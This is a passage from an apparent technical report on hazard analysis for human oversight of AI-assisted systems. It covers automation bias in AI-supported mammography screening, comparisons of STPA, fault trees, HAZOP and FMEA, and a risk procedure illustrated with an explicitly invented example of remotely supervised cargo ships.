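In the trial's first 40,000 AI-supported examinations, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. The conditional error rate also depends on how many cancers in this group were visible but missed. The full trial had about 82 interval cancers in the AI group. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. At that rate, 16 to 25 of the 82 would have been visible. Researchers could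 check how many of the visible ones had low scores and compare that number with the number of low-scoring cancers that radiologists found.

### Better averages, worse at catching the AI's misses

MASAI's good results are compatible with the laboratory findings because the total miss rate combines two groups of cancers:

P(miss) = P(AI misses) × P(reader misses | AI misses) + P(AI finds) × P(reader misses | AI finds)

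Brancato and colleagues' figures can illustrate this if we assume that radiologists who saw the AI's result missed 80 percent of the cancers that the AI missed. The rest of the 15.5 percent of cancers they missed in total must then be ones that the AI correctly flagged and the radiologists dismissed.

| | Cancers the AI missed (1 in 6) | Cancers the AI found (5 in 6) | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
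| Missed by a radiologist reading alone | 49% | 27% | 31% |
| Missed by a radiologist who sees the AI's result | 80% (assumed) | 3% | 15.5% |

Here the AI halves the total number of missed cancers, even though radiologists become much worse at catching the ones it misses. The gain is larger than the loss because the AI finds five cancers for every one it misses.

When radiologists see the AI's result, the remaining misses are also mostly cancers that the AI can't detect. These account for 86 percent of the misses, compared with 27 percent when radiologists read alone. If those cancers have something in common, one group of patients could be worse off while the average improves. A possible example is invasive lobular cancer, which can look subtle on a mammogram. In MASAI, it was the only main type that radiologists found less often with AI, in 31 women compared with 40. The difference could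 easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that doesn't support the idea that the AI gives these cancers low scores. An analyst should still check results by cancer type as well as overall.

### The reader in an event tree

An event tree starts from one event and traces what could happen next. For 1,000 cancers like those in Brancato and colleagues' study, the first branch separates the 833 that the AI finds from the 167 that it misses. The next branch is the radiologist's decision. The number of cancers that both miss depends on the probability the analyst assigns to the radiologist missing a cancer that the AI has missed.

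| Probability used for the radiologist | Cancers that both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 31%, the average when reading alone | 51 |
| 49%, the rate for cancers the AI missed, without seeing its result | 82 |
| 80%, the assumed rate after seeing its result | 133 |

The rise from 51 to 82 comes from cancers that are hard for both the radiologist and the AI to detect, and the rise from 82 to 133 comes from the AI's influence on the radiologist. A different display might reduce that influence, but it won't make a faint tumour easier to see. Detecting faint tumours would need another safeguard, such as a different type of imaging.

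In a fault tree, the top event could be "a woman with cancer is cleared". An OR gate beneath it would join two AND gates, one for cancers that both the AI and the radiologist miss, and another for cancers that the AI flags but the radiologist dismisses. The first AND gate requires the probability that the radiologist misses a cancer given that the AI has missed it, a conditional probability like the one in the tree for the inattentive driver. For a system like MASAI's, the tree should include a second radiologist only for examinations that score 10. Examinations with lower scores get only one reader, so adding a second beneath every AI miss would count a safeguard that those examinations don't have.

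### From the laboratory to the clinic

The conditional rates come from experiments in which AI errors and cancers were far more common than in practice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30 percent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and in Taib and colleagues', 23 percent of the examinations contained cancers that the AI had missed. In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 examinations they read with scores of 1 to 7. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume in estimating the time saved, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer.

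Radiologists may be more alert in an experiment than in a clinic. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used mammograms from ordinary screening, where the original radiologists had recalled 61 percent of the women with cancer. The study's radiologists read the same images without AI and recalled 81 percent. They didn't know how many cancers were in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suspect they gradually realised there were many and lowered their threshold for recall. In a clinic, where almost everyone is healthy, radiologists might therefore miss more of the cancers that the AI fails to mark than they do in experiments.

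Other differences could have the opposite effect. The radiologists in Brancato's and Al-Bazzaz's studies lacked earlier images for comparison, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study had little experience working with AI, so they may not have learned when to distrust it. It is therefore hard to say whether the laboratory rates are too high or too low.

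Radiologists' trust in the AI can also change over time. Cancer detection increased by 20 percent in MASAI's interim results and by 29 percent in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing trust in the AI may partly explain the difference. That trust would be dangerous if the AI got worse. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues might overlook a change in the AI's performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local images. This would measure how often the AI misses cancers, but a hospital would need to include its radiologists in the test to learn how often they catch those misses.

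### Delayed display and independent reading

The evidence is weak that radiologists are misled less often just because they see the AI's result after forming their own opinion. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and secretly changed 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1 percent of cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9 percent when they saw it after an initial reading.

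Having radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI's output gives little protection if they can then abandon that opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed their ratings because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, but others did so because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

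Pesapane and colleagues also tested saliency maps, shown as heatmaps. These roughly halved the two error rates, to 17.8 and 17.2 percent. However, the radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may have helped. The researchers had also changed the recommendations by hand, while the heatmaps presumably still reflected the AI's original calculation. The radiologists could have noticed a mismatch between the two and suspected an error, whereas an AI that is really mistaken may produce a heatmap that fits its mistake. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane cautions that a saliency map can make a wrong assessment more convincing. A cancer the AI has overlooked may not appear on the map at all.

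Showing radiologists the AI's scores does not prevent every error either. Dratsch has suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). But the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study saw a score for every examination and still missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI.

Independent reading has better support. When Brancato and colleagues counted a cancer as found if either the radiologist or the AI had flagged it, sensitivity was 91.8 percent, compared with 84.5 percent when the radiologist saw the AI's result and made the decision. But false alarms rose from 8.2 to 17 percent. The pairs were simulated, with no discussion to resolve disagreements. Brancato and colleagues also cite a prospective study by Dembrower and colleagues of over 55,000 women, in which one radiologist plus AI detected 4 percent more cancers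 than two radiologists.

Even if radiologists first read a scan independently, the AI's result could sway them when they discuss it. If one radiologist suspects a cancer that the AI has missed, colleagues who see the AI's result may decide against recalling the patient. A screening programme could have radiologists discuss the images before they see the result, and record every case in which seeing it changed their decision.

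Another option is to make the AI flag more examinations. Taib and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie, recommend that vendors prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. In Brancato and colleagues' study, lowering the AI's threshold from 20 to 10 percent reduced the number of cancers it missed from seven to five, but raised the share of healthy breasts it flagged from 4.8 to 10.7 percent. Checking more marks also takes time. Taib and colleagues' readers spent a median of 25 seconds on examinations with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

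## One system, several methods: what the comparisons show

In breast screening, researchers can measure how often radiologists and the AI miss the same cancers. Engineers usually have to choose a hazard analysis method before they have data like that. Studies that apply several methods to one system could help them choose, but such studies are few and often use simple systems.

### Fifteen methods for ships supervised from shore

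An automated ship can sail with a small crew or none while an operator on land monitors it and takes control in difficult places, such as a cramped harbour. The operator knows only what the sensors, the data link and the screens convey. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, asked which methods could cover the hazards of such a control centre. They grouped the hazards by source:

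- Data communication, such as a disturbed link with no backup.
- The human-machine interface, such as a broken display.
- The operator, who may misread the data or lack practice in steering a ship with a joystick.
- Insufficiencies in equipment that works as built, such as a cluttered screen or a poor warning that the picture is out of date.

They then used their own expert judgement to rate 15 methods against these sources. The table combines the first two sources because every method got the same rating for both.

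| Method | Communication and interface | Operator | Insufficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Yes | Yes, citing other work | Yes, citing other work |
| FTA | Yes | Yes, citing other work | Yes, citing other work |
| HAZOP | Yes | Yes, citing other work | Yes, citing other work |
| Bayesian networks | Yes | Yes, citing other work | Yes, citing other work |
| FMEA, which asks how each component could fail | Yes | Yes, citing other work | No |
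| Event trees | Yes | Yes, citing other work | No |
| FRAM, which models how normal variations in work combine | Yes | Yes | No |
| RBAT, a European risk assessment tool for automated ships | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automation risks | Yes | No | Yes |
| CRIOP, a method for reviewing control centres | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHERPA, THERP, SLIM, Petro-HRA and APOA, which analyse human error | No | Yes | No |

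FTA and HAZOP therefore do as well as STPA, but only with extensions. Their ratings for insufficiencies share a single source, the automation risks method, which also has its own row. The source for HAZOP's operator rating is a general review of the HAZOP literature.

A "yes" is also little evidence of quality, since Neurohr and colleagues did not assess how well a method covers a source. Some of their ratings are debatable. They give RBAT a "no" for the operator, although their description of it includes the operator's response time and workload. They had not yet analysed a real control centre with any of the methods. In one literature review they cite, STPA was the only method applied with explicit attention to the link between ship and shore.

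They recommend either one broad method, such as STPA, with suitable extensions, or two methods that fill each other's gaps, such as RBAT and FRAM.

### The automation risks method

Kramer and colleagues developed the automation risks method for automated cars, and others have since applied it to ships. The method adapts parts of HAZOP and FTA to find and evaluate hazardous scenarios. The analysis starts from a diagram of the system's functions and the information that passes between them.

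The harbour example, which does not come from Kramer or Neurohr, shows how the two parts fit together. One function is to show the operator the surrounding traffic. The guide word "late" produces the deviation "the picture is eight seconds old". This may do no harm on the open sea, but in the harbour a ferry could leave its berth during those eight seconds, and the operator could steer into its path.

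The team can then draw a fault tree for that scenario. An AND gate joins three events: the link delays the picture, the ferry turns during the delay, and nothing on the screen shows that the picture is old. The ferry's turn is ordinary traffic, so a list of equipment faults would omit it, even though the scenario is dangerous only if the ferry turns. The team can reproduce the scenario in a simulator. The third event also suggests a safeguard, such as dimming the picture when it is out of date.

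The tree helps less when the operator sees the dimmed picture and has learned to ignore it. According to Neurohr and colleagues' ratings, nobody had yet applied the method to hazards that come from the operator.

### Two analyses of the same brakes

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) counted what each method found in a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Beer applied failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes through the components one by one, and Sulaman applied STPA.

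FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA produced 22. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 of the FMEA hazards, because some of the STPA ones were broader. That left 11 hazards that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found. (The published diagram gives nine for STPA alone, but the table that matches the hazards has 11.)

Only STPA found that a false signal could make the car brake for no reason, while only FMEA found that the car might fail to switch from automatic to manual braking, or that an attacker's device could pose as a sensor. The two analyses took about the same time, by the researchers' rough estimate. STPA gave more detailed causes, including delayed messages between components. FMEA ranked the hazards by scoring each from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores. The failed switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of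 125.

Neither method found a hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system has little human input, but it first warns the driver and brakes only if the driver does not respond. A driver might ignore the warning after several false alarms, or watch the road less closely because the car can brake by itself. The diagram they worked from includes a warning indicator but no driver. STPA can treat the driver as a controller only if the analyst puts the driver in the diagram.

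Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied the four methods to automatic emergency braking and evaluated them using a theory of why people accept and use new technology. This evaluation is useful to a company that wants its engineers to adopt a method, but a method that is easy to use can still miss hazards. Sun, Li and Zio also discuss combining the four methods. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over functional hazard analysis for systems with several interacting, software-heavy parts.

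### A robot that supports patients during mammography

Some patients can't hold the positions a mammogram requires, and staff can't hold them in place because of the radiation. Researchers at the University of York are developing MammoBot, a two-armed robot, to support these patients. Heat-sensing cameras estimate the patient's posture, the robot plans a movement, and a radiographer approves it. Safety therefore depends on the robot's estimate and on how carefully the radiographer checks it.

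*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* applies both SHARD, a method derived from HAZOP, and STPA to the same diagram of the procedure. The team applied SHARD's five guide words ("omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value") to each step and decision, leaving out combinations that made no sense, and recorded 77 deviations. Using STPA, the team identified 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, plus seven errors that could occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much.

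The team used the results to revise the robot's 19 existing safety and performance requirements and to write eight new ones. It credited each change to one or both methods.

| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised requirements | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |

One of the changes credited to SHARD alone is that a stop request must work even if the screen software has stalled. Two changes credited to STPA alone deal with what the radiographer understands. The robot must show when a posture estimate is still provisional, and it must be clear at each stage whether the robot or the radiographer decides when to continue. If the robot didn't mark provisional estimates, a radiographer could mistake one for final and approve a movement based on it.

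These counts don't show which method is better at finding hazards, because the team divided the work in advance. It limited STPA to human actions and did not repeat the technical faults that SHARD had already covered. The credits are also not always exact. A requirement to check on the patient before each exposure and each major movement is listed in the table under STPA alone, but the earlier SHARD analysis included both the possibility that staff might skip this check and a recommendation to make it mandatory before every new step.

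STPA's contribution is clearer in the causes it identifies. SHARD lists misread signals and rushed confirmation as causes of a patient being wrongly marked as ready. When a radiographer accepts an unstable posture estimate, STPA lists overtrust in automation as a cause, which needs a different remedy from haste. The study doesn't report how long either analysis took, and the team has not yet tested whether the new requirements make the robot safer.

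### Leveson's critique of the older methods

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that FTA, HAZOP and similar methods rest on incomplete assumptions about accidents. These methods treat an accident as a chain of events that begins when a component fails, a person makes a mistake, or operating conditions deviate and cause a failure. The remedy is then to make the parts more reliable or put barriers between one failure and the next.

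Leveson thinks this account has become less adequate since the 1970s, as computers took over control and operators moved from running equipment to supervising automation. Software can do exactly what its developers intended and still be dangerous. Operators may do the wrong thing because they are confused about the system's state. Leveson expects AI in process control to worsen these problems.

The main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. According to Leveson, the protection devices worked as designed.

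The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the pressure changes were normal. Like the plant's designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. A trained model can similarly become dangerous if conditions change after testing.

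The explosion is a better argument against looking only for broken parts than against HAZOP. Leveson acknowledges that HAZOP considers deviations as well as failures, and the guide word "other than" could lead a team to ask what would happen with a different catalyst. But whether the team used HAZOP or STPA, someone would still have to question the assumption that the reaction was impossible.

### The fertiliser plant

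Leveson's most direct evidence is a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues, which used a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into operation, and independent reviewers had checked the results. The team produced 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when another unit shut down. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

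A separate team, which did not know about the fire, then analysed the system with STPA, using only information from before the plant started up. The team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrective actions. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the system less well, although its members could ask questions about it. According to Leveson, the HAZOP did not adequately consider missing feedback, conflicting commands, operators' assumptions about the automation, or common causes that defeat redundancy. These gaps matter for systems that depend on learned attention, because the same kinds of causes contributed to many of their failures.

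An important weakness of the comparison is that the researchers applied STPA after HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire, so on this incident STPA could only match HAZOP or do better. A fairer test would also include plants that had an accident after an STPA, or would insert the same flaws, unknown to the teams, into several designs and have both an STPA team and a HAZOP team analyze each design.

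Differences between analysts are also hard to separate from differences between methods. Leveson says that many published comparisons put expert HAZOP teams against people who are new to STPA. In Sulaman and colleagues' study, one person carried out each analysis. Beer had 20 years of experience in industry and Sulaman had five years in research, so if only one of them found a hazard, the reason might be the analyst's experience instead of the method. Several analysts would have to use each method to separate the two effects.

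Leveson also says STPA has cost less than other standard methods in other industries, but that cost comparisons with HAZOP are still needed. The fertiliser plant study suggests STPA can be much quicker, while Sulaman and colleagues found no major difference from FMEA.

### Extending the older methods

Leveson writes that attempts to extend the traditional methods to software and similar factors have not succeeded in practice. This seems too sweeping, because Pai's fault tree for the runway-sign detector produces a target that engineers can test. The evidence for HILLS, the version of HAZOP for trained components, is weaker.

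Another extension applies failure modes to the exchanges between a person and a machine. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that advises air traffic controllers. The example draws on an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it earlier.

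In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it into the landing sequence, and the controller can accept the AI's recommendation or use another plan. The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the controller and the AI side by side. Each of them observes, orients, decides and acts.
2. Mark every point where information passes from one to the other.
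3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each exchange. For the AI's output, the list covers accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. For the person, it asks whether they use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.
4. Rewrite each relevant failure mode for the particular exchange.
5. Trace its causes and effects through the diagram.

"Unstable output" becomes "the recommended sequence keeps changing" when applied to the exchange in which the AI recommends a landing sequence. Two other entries are a recommendation that the controller can't understand and one that takes too long to understand. Larwood and colleagues trace the incomprehensible recommendation to unusual data at the edge of the AI's operational design domain, or to small changes in the input that keep altering the sequence. In response, some controllers might start to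 ignore the AI, while others might accept its advice without understanding it.

A standard HAZOP could find the changing sequence, but none of its usual guide words points directly to it. "Other than" suggests a wrong sequence, but here each version might be reasonable by itself, and the danger comes from the changes between versions. The list also prompts the team to consider how a controller's trust changes after repeated bad advice, which is harder to find by examining one recommendation at a time.

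Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the controller when the AI nears the edge of its domain, though they note that this can be hard to detect. They also suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in how often controllers accept the AI's advice. They intend the method to supplement established safety analysis and do not compare it with HAZOP or STPA on the same system.

### Probabilities and STPA

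The older methods keep one clear advantage, since a fault tree can produce a probability. In the accident model behind STPA, Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can keep the system within safe limits, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. An STPA of breast screening could show that a low AI score might lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer, but not whether this happens often enough to justify a second reader. A fault tree could show that if the analyst had the right conditional probabilities.

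Some methods use ratings where probabilities are not available. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, apply the car industry's standard procedure to five weaknesses of the networks that interpret camera images. The procedure rates how severe each hazard is, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and whether the driver can prevent the harm. They judge that the driver could possibly regain control when an imaginary obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre. But their analysis covers cars with enough automation that the driver does not have to watch the road constantly. The rating therefore depends on an assumption about the driver's attention, which they do not measure.

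Experiments can add numbers to STPA. Senczyszyn and colleagues tried their version of STPA for reinforcement learning on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. One network controls the whole flight, so they divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They tested obstacle avoidance separately while varying the wind and the obstacles.

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
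|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 metres per second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| 9 metres per second | 55% |
| 18 metres per second | 40% |

A cluster of three trees instead of one reduced the success rate to 90 percent even without wind. The researchers attributed most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They could link these manoeuvres to wind and obstacles but could not explain the network's internal decisions.

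STPA also drew attention to a hazard that the success rate alone would have missed. The first step of the analysis defined coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard. The drone came that close even in the simplest test, with one tree and no wind, where every flight succeeded.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its basic training. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the hazard they had just observed. The simplest test also had only 20 flights, and a drone that fails one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12 percent of the time.

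The researchers added stronger winds to the drone's training, along with a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they have not yet reported the results. No person supervised the simulated drone, so the success rates don't show how often an operator would notice a dangerous approach in time to intervene.

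## What an adapted risk management procedure would need to include

A procedure for systems that depend on learned attention needs both STPA, to find how a person might miss a danger, and fault trees, to work out how much missing it would matter. The eight steps below are ordered so that each method has the information it needs.

One example, invented along with its figures, illustrates all of them. A supervisor on shore oversees three small automated cargo ships, each with eight cameras. The supervisor's screen can show only six of the 24 feeds at once, so a learned model chooses which ones to show. Its developers trained it on records of which feeds earlier supervisors had opened. The ships steer themselves and use radar to avoid traffic, and the supervisor can stop any of them. Kayaks reflect radar poorly, so they get their own entry in the hazard log, the running record of a system's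 hazards with their causes, safeguards and evidence.

### 1. State what the person must notice, and how fast

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden project on people and technology in nuclear plants, Bye (2026) asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" Bye observes that designers have often considered the person's role last, and argues that they should build it in from the start.

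The requirement for the kayaks follows from the ship's stopping distance. A ship entering the harbour at 3 metres per second (about 6 knots) needs 150 metres to stop. The supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice a kayak, decide and press the stop button, and the data link adds another 2 seconds. The ship covers 66 metres in those 22 seconds, so the kayak has to be on the screen by the time the ship is 216 metres away. If the camera can pick out a kayak at 400 metres, the model has about a minute to select that feed.

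The log entry can now start with the requirement that the stop command must reach the ship while the ship is at least 150 metres from any kayak in its path. A team can test this in a simulator, which it could not do with "the supervisor monitors the harbour". The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, is closer to the vague version. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but not that they notice any particular thing within a given time.

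### 2. Fix the operational design domain

The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Test results are evidence only for those conditions. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define such a domain.

Bye describes a trained controller that kept a tank in a chemical plant at the right level, where a conventional controller wasn't an option. Engineers can test a controller like this for its intended use if they confine it to a few inputs and outputs. A model that selects pictures of a harbour is much harder to confine because anything might appear in front of the cameras, so the limits have to come from how the company uses the ships.

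The kayak entry might specify daylight, visibility of at least a kilometre and light wind. It should also limit the supervisor's workload, for instance to three ships at a time and two hours without a break, because a supervisor watching six ships will probably miss more than one watching three.

Bye also warns of hidden links into the control loop. Engineers can safely use a language model to search old incident reports because they have time to check the results. If someone later connects the same tool to the control room to advise operators, it can affect the plant immediately and needs a new assessment.

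### 3. Look for hazards in the information flows and the control loops

The team can now apply guide words to the information that passes between the cameras, the model, the screen and the supervisor. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes some new ones. Chambers is a researcher at the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), but the proposal is not HSE policy. The paper's example is a driverless vehicle that carries parts around a factory. "Misinterpretation" describes the vehicle mistaking a reflective floor for open space. "Overconfidence" describes it attempting a risky manoeuvre because it overestimates the chance that the way is clear, and "drift" describes it moving erratically as the factory changes.

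Some of the new words describe causes rather than deviations. "Generalisation failure", for example, explains why the vehicle might not respond to an unfamiliar obstacle, but a team that began with "no response" would find the same problem and might also think of other causes. These words are probably most useful as a second list, for asking why a deviation could happen.

For the ships, the ordinary guide word "no" gives the deviation "the kayak's feed does not appear". One possible cause, suggested by the guide word "as well as", is that a large ferry fills another camera's view and takes the last place on the screen.

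The team should also draw the control loops, because examining one flow at a time is less likely to reveal problems that involve a whole loop. The supervisor judges the harbour from the screen, so when all six pictures are quiet, the harbour seems quiet too. A slower loop runs through training. The model learned from the feeds that supervisors opened, and supervisors had no reason to open a feed because of a kayak they hadn't noticed, so the model may overlook the same things people do.

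Article 9 of the AI Act, which DATUREX's *Art. 9 AI Act* reproduces, requires providers to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". It doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could use HAZOP, STPA or an unstructured discussion.

### 4. Use fault trees for hardware and targets, and write in the dependence

Fault trees are still the right tool for the cameras, the data link and the screen, because engineers can measure how often such parts fail. Engineers can also use fault trees to set targets for the model and the supervisor, provided the trees show what the safeguards have in common.

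Chambers' work illustrates how easily this goes wrong. One of the four methods in the proposal is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simple relative of the fault tree. It multiplies how often something triggers a hazard by the probability that each layer of protection fails. In the factory example, drift in the AI causes a navigation error once in ten years.

| Layer of protection | Probability of failure | Chambers' note on independence |
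|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's AI detects an anomaly and stops | 0.1 | May share training data with the main AI |
| An operator overrides the vehicle remotely | 0.1 | The operator may be tired or slow |
| A separate laser-based system avoids the collision | 0.01 | Uses a different sensor and algorithm |
| An operator presses a hard-wired stop button | 0.1 | Doesn't depend on the AI software |

Multiplying all the figures gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000 years. But the override and the button both depend on the operator noticing the vehicle, unless somebody else is standing near the button. Counting the operator only once gives one collision in 100,000 years, which meets the target with no margin. If the anomaly detector also fails whenever the main AI does, because both learned from similar data, the rate rises to one in 10,000 years,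 ten times the target.

Chambers concludes that nobody can assume the layers are independent. The notes in the table record most of these doubts, but the multiplication doesn't account for them. The proposal's fault tree does better in one place. It lists the same numbered basic event, "insufficient or biased training data", under both path planning and obstacle detection, so anyone who calculates with the tree can see that one cause affects both branches.

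The analyst also needs to put the AI in the right place in the tree. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), a paper from the energy company Equinor, distinguishes an AI that is itself a safety barrier, such as one that shuts down equipment, from one that affects how well a person performs a safety-critical task. The ships' camera model belongs in the second group. It doesn't stop anything, so the analyst should put it beneath "the supervisor does not stop the ship" and not count it as an extra safeguard.

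Suppose a small craft lies in the path of one of the ships 50 times a year. The company's target is at most one collision in 1,000 years.

| | Kayaks | Other small craft |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 10% | 90% |
| The ship does not avoid the craft by itself | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The model does not show the feed in time | 40% | 2% |
| The supervisor misses the craft when the feed is on the screen | 10% | 10% |
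| The supervisor does not stop the ship, for either reason | 46% | 11.8% |

Averaging each safeguard's failure rate over all craft and multiplying the averages gives one collision in about 1,200 years, which meets the target. Calculating the risk separately for kayaks and other craft gives one in 425 years. Kayaks account for 98 percent of that risk because they are difficult for both the radar and the model.

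Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the providers have chosen in advance. Deriving a threshold from a fault tree at least gives the provider a reason for choosing it.

### 5. Measure how people perform when the AI is wrong

The simplest remedy for the kayaks is to always show each ship's forward camera in harbour and let the model choose only the other three feeds. However, this removes the cue the supervisor had in the original design, where a kayak's feed appeared on the screen because the model had reacted to it, and the change might catch the supervisor's eye. With a fixed feed, the supervisor has to notice the kayak unprompted, so the team can't reuse the old miss rate of 10 percent.

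To get a new one, the team adds kayaks that the model ignores to recorded harbour traffic and asks supervisors to work through it in a simulator. Supervisors with three ships miss 30 percent of the kayaks. Those who have only one ship in harbour at a time miss 36 out of 300, or 12 percent. Allowing another 1 percent for a broken camera or link, the results are:

| Design | The supervisor does not stop for a kayak | Expected collisions with small craft |
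|---|---|---|
| The model chooses all six feeds | 46% | One in 425 years |
| Forward cameras always on, three ships in harbour | 31% | One in 630 years |
| Forward cameras always on, one ship in harbour | 13% | One in 1,400 years |

Only the last design meets the target, provided the supervisors' true miss rate is below about 18 percent. With 36 misses in 300 trials, the team can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 16 percent. With 12 misses in 100 trials, the upper limit would be about 19 percent, so 100 trials would not have been enough.

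Asking supervisors what they would do is no substitute for such trials. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites cockpit experiments in which pilots shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying that they would not. Explanations from the AI may not help much. In a study of clinicians that Stein cites, a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and by 9.1 points when it also gave explanations. An accurate AI raised accuracy by only 2.9 to 4.4 points.

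Bye suggests that analysts can still use existing methods for estimating human error, because most modern ones start from the person rather than the technology. The methods do seem usable, but the error rates that analysts put into them seem to need revision. Radiologists, for instance, missed many more of the cancers that an AI had missed when they had seen its result than when they had not.

The AI Act does not require this kind of measurement of the people in charge, only that they can "remain aware" of automation bias (Article 14). Awareness is a weak safeguard, since a systematic review that Stein cites found the bias even in people who knew the system was imperfect.

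### 6. Define handover, fallback and the authority to stop

In 2010, operators at the Arkansas Nuclear One power plant did not finish switching the control rods from automatic to manual, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, cite this incident as an example of a failed handover and consider handover one of the main barriers to safe automation. They applied STPA to handovers between an operator and an AI, in both directions.

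Their analysis relies on fallback triggers, conditions agreed in advance that should lead to a change of control. Examples are a breached safety margin, a fault in the automation or a departure from the conditions for which engineers designed it. The unsafe actions they identified include these:

- The machine asks the operator to take over when the process has already reached its critical phase.
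- The operator takes over without yet understanding the state of the plant.
- The operator keeps watching for a trigger that has already appeared.
- The machine does not take control from an operator who has become incapacitated.

The last item is easy to forget in a procedure that treats the person as the final safeguard. Mascherona and colleagues have not yet applied the analysis to a real reactor, and they propose automated start-up as the first case. Their remedies, such as redundancy and better training, are general, so a usable procedure needs to add times and names.

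For the ships, the team decides that the stop button will cut the speed and then hold the ship in position with its thrusters. Article 14 requires a "stop" function that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, and a ship drifting across a harbour without power is not safe. If the data link carries no signal for 5 seconds, the ship stops itself in the same way. The supervisor can stop a ship without asking anyone, even if it delays a delivery. A second operator takes manual control only once the ship is stationary, so that there is no handover while a kayak is getting closer.

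### 7. Monitor drift and near misses

The figures in the log entry describe one harbour at one time. If a kayak club opens nearby, the risk rises even though the ships haven't changed. Chambers warns that reassessing a system periodically, or in response to a triggering event, can miss risks that change over time.

Near-miss reports also leave out any kayak that nobody saw, so the company needs to check a random sample of recordings as well. Stein recommends monitoring people as well as the AI, by tracking how often they accept or change its recommendations and how many planted errors they catch. A falling share of caught errors could be an early sign of over-reliance that the AI's accuracy figures would not show.

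The monitoring part of the kayak entry might look like this:

| What the company records | When it reopens the entry |
|---|---|
| Kayaks in a ship's path, from sampled recordings | More than 8 a year, compared with the 5 assumed |
| Planted kayaks that supervisors miss in training sessions | More than 18% |
| Kayaks whose feed the model shows in time | Below 50%, compared with the 60% assumed |
| Closest distance between a moving ship and a kayak | Any approach within 50 metres |

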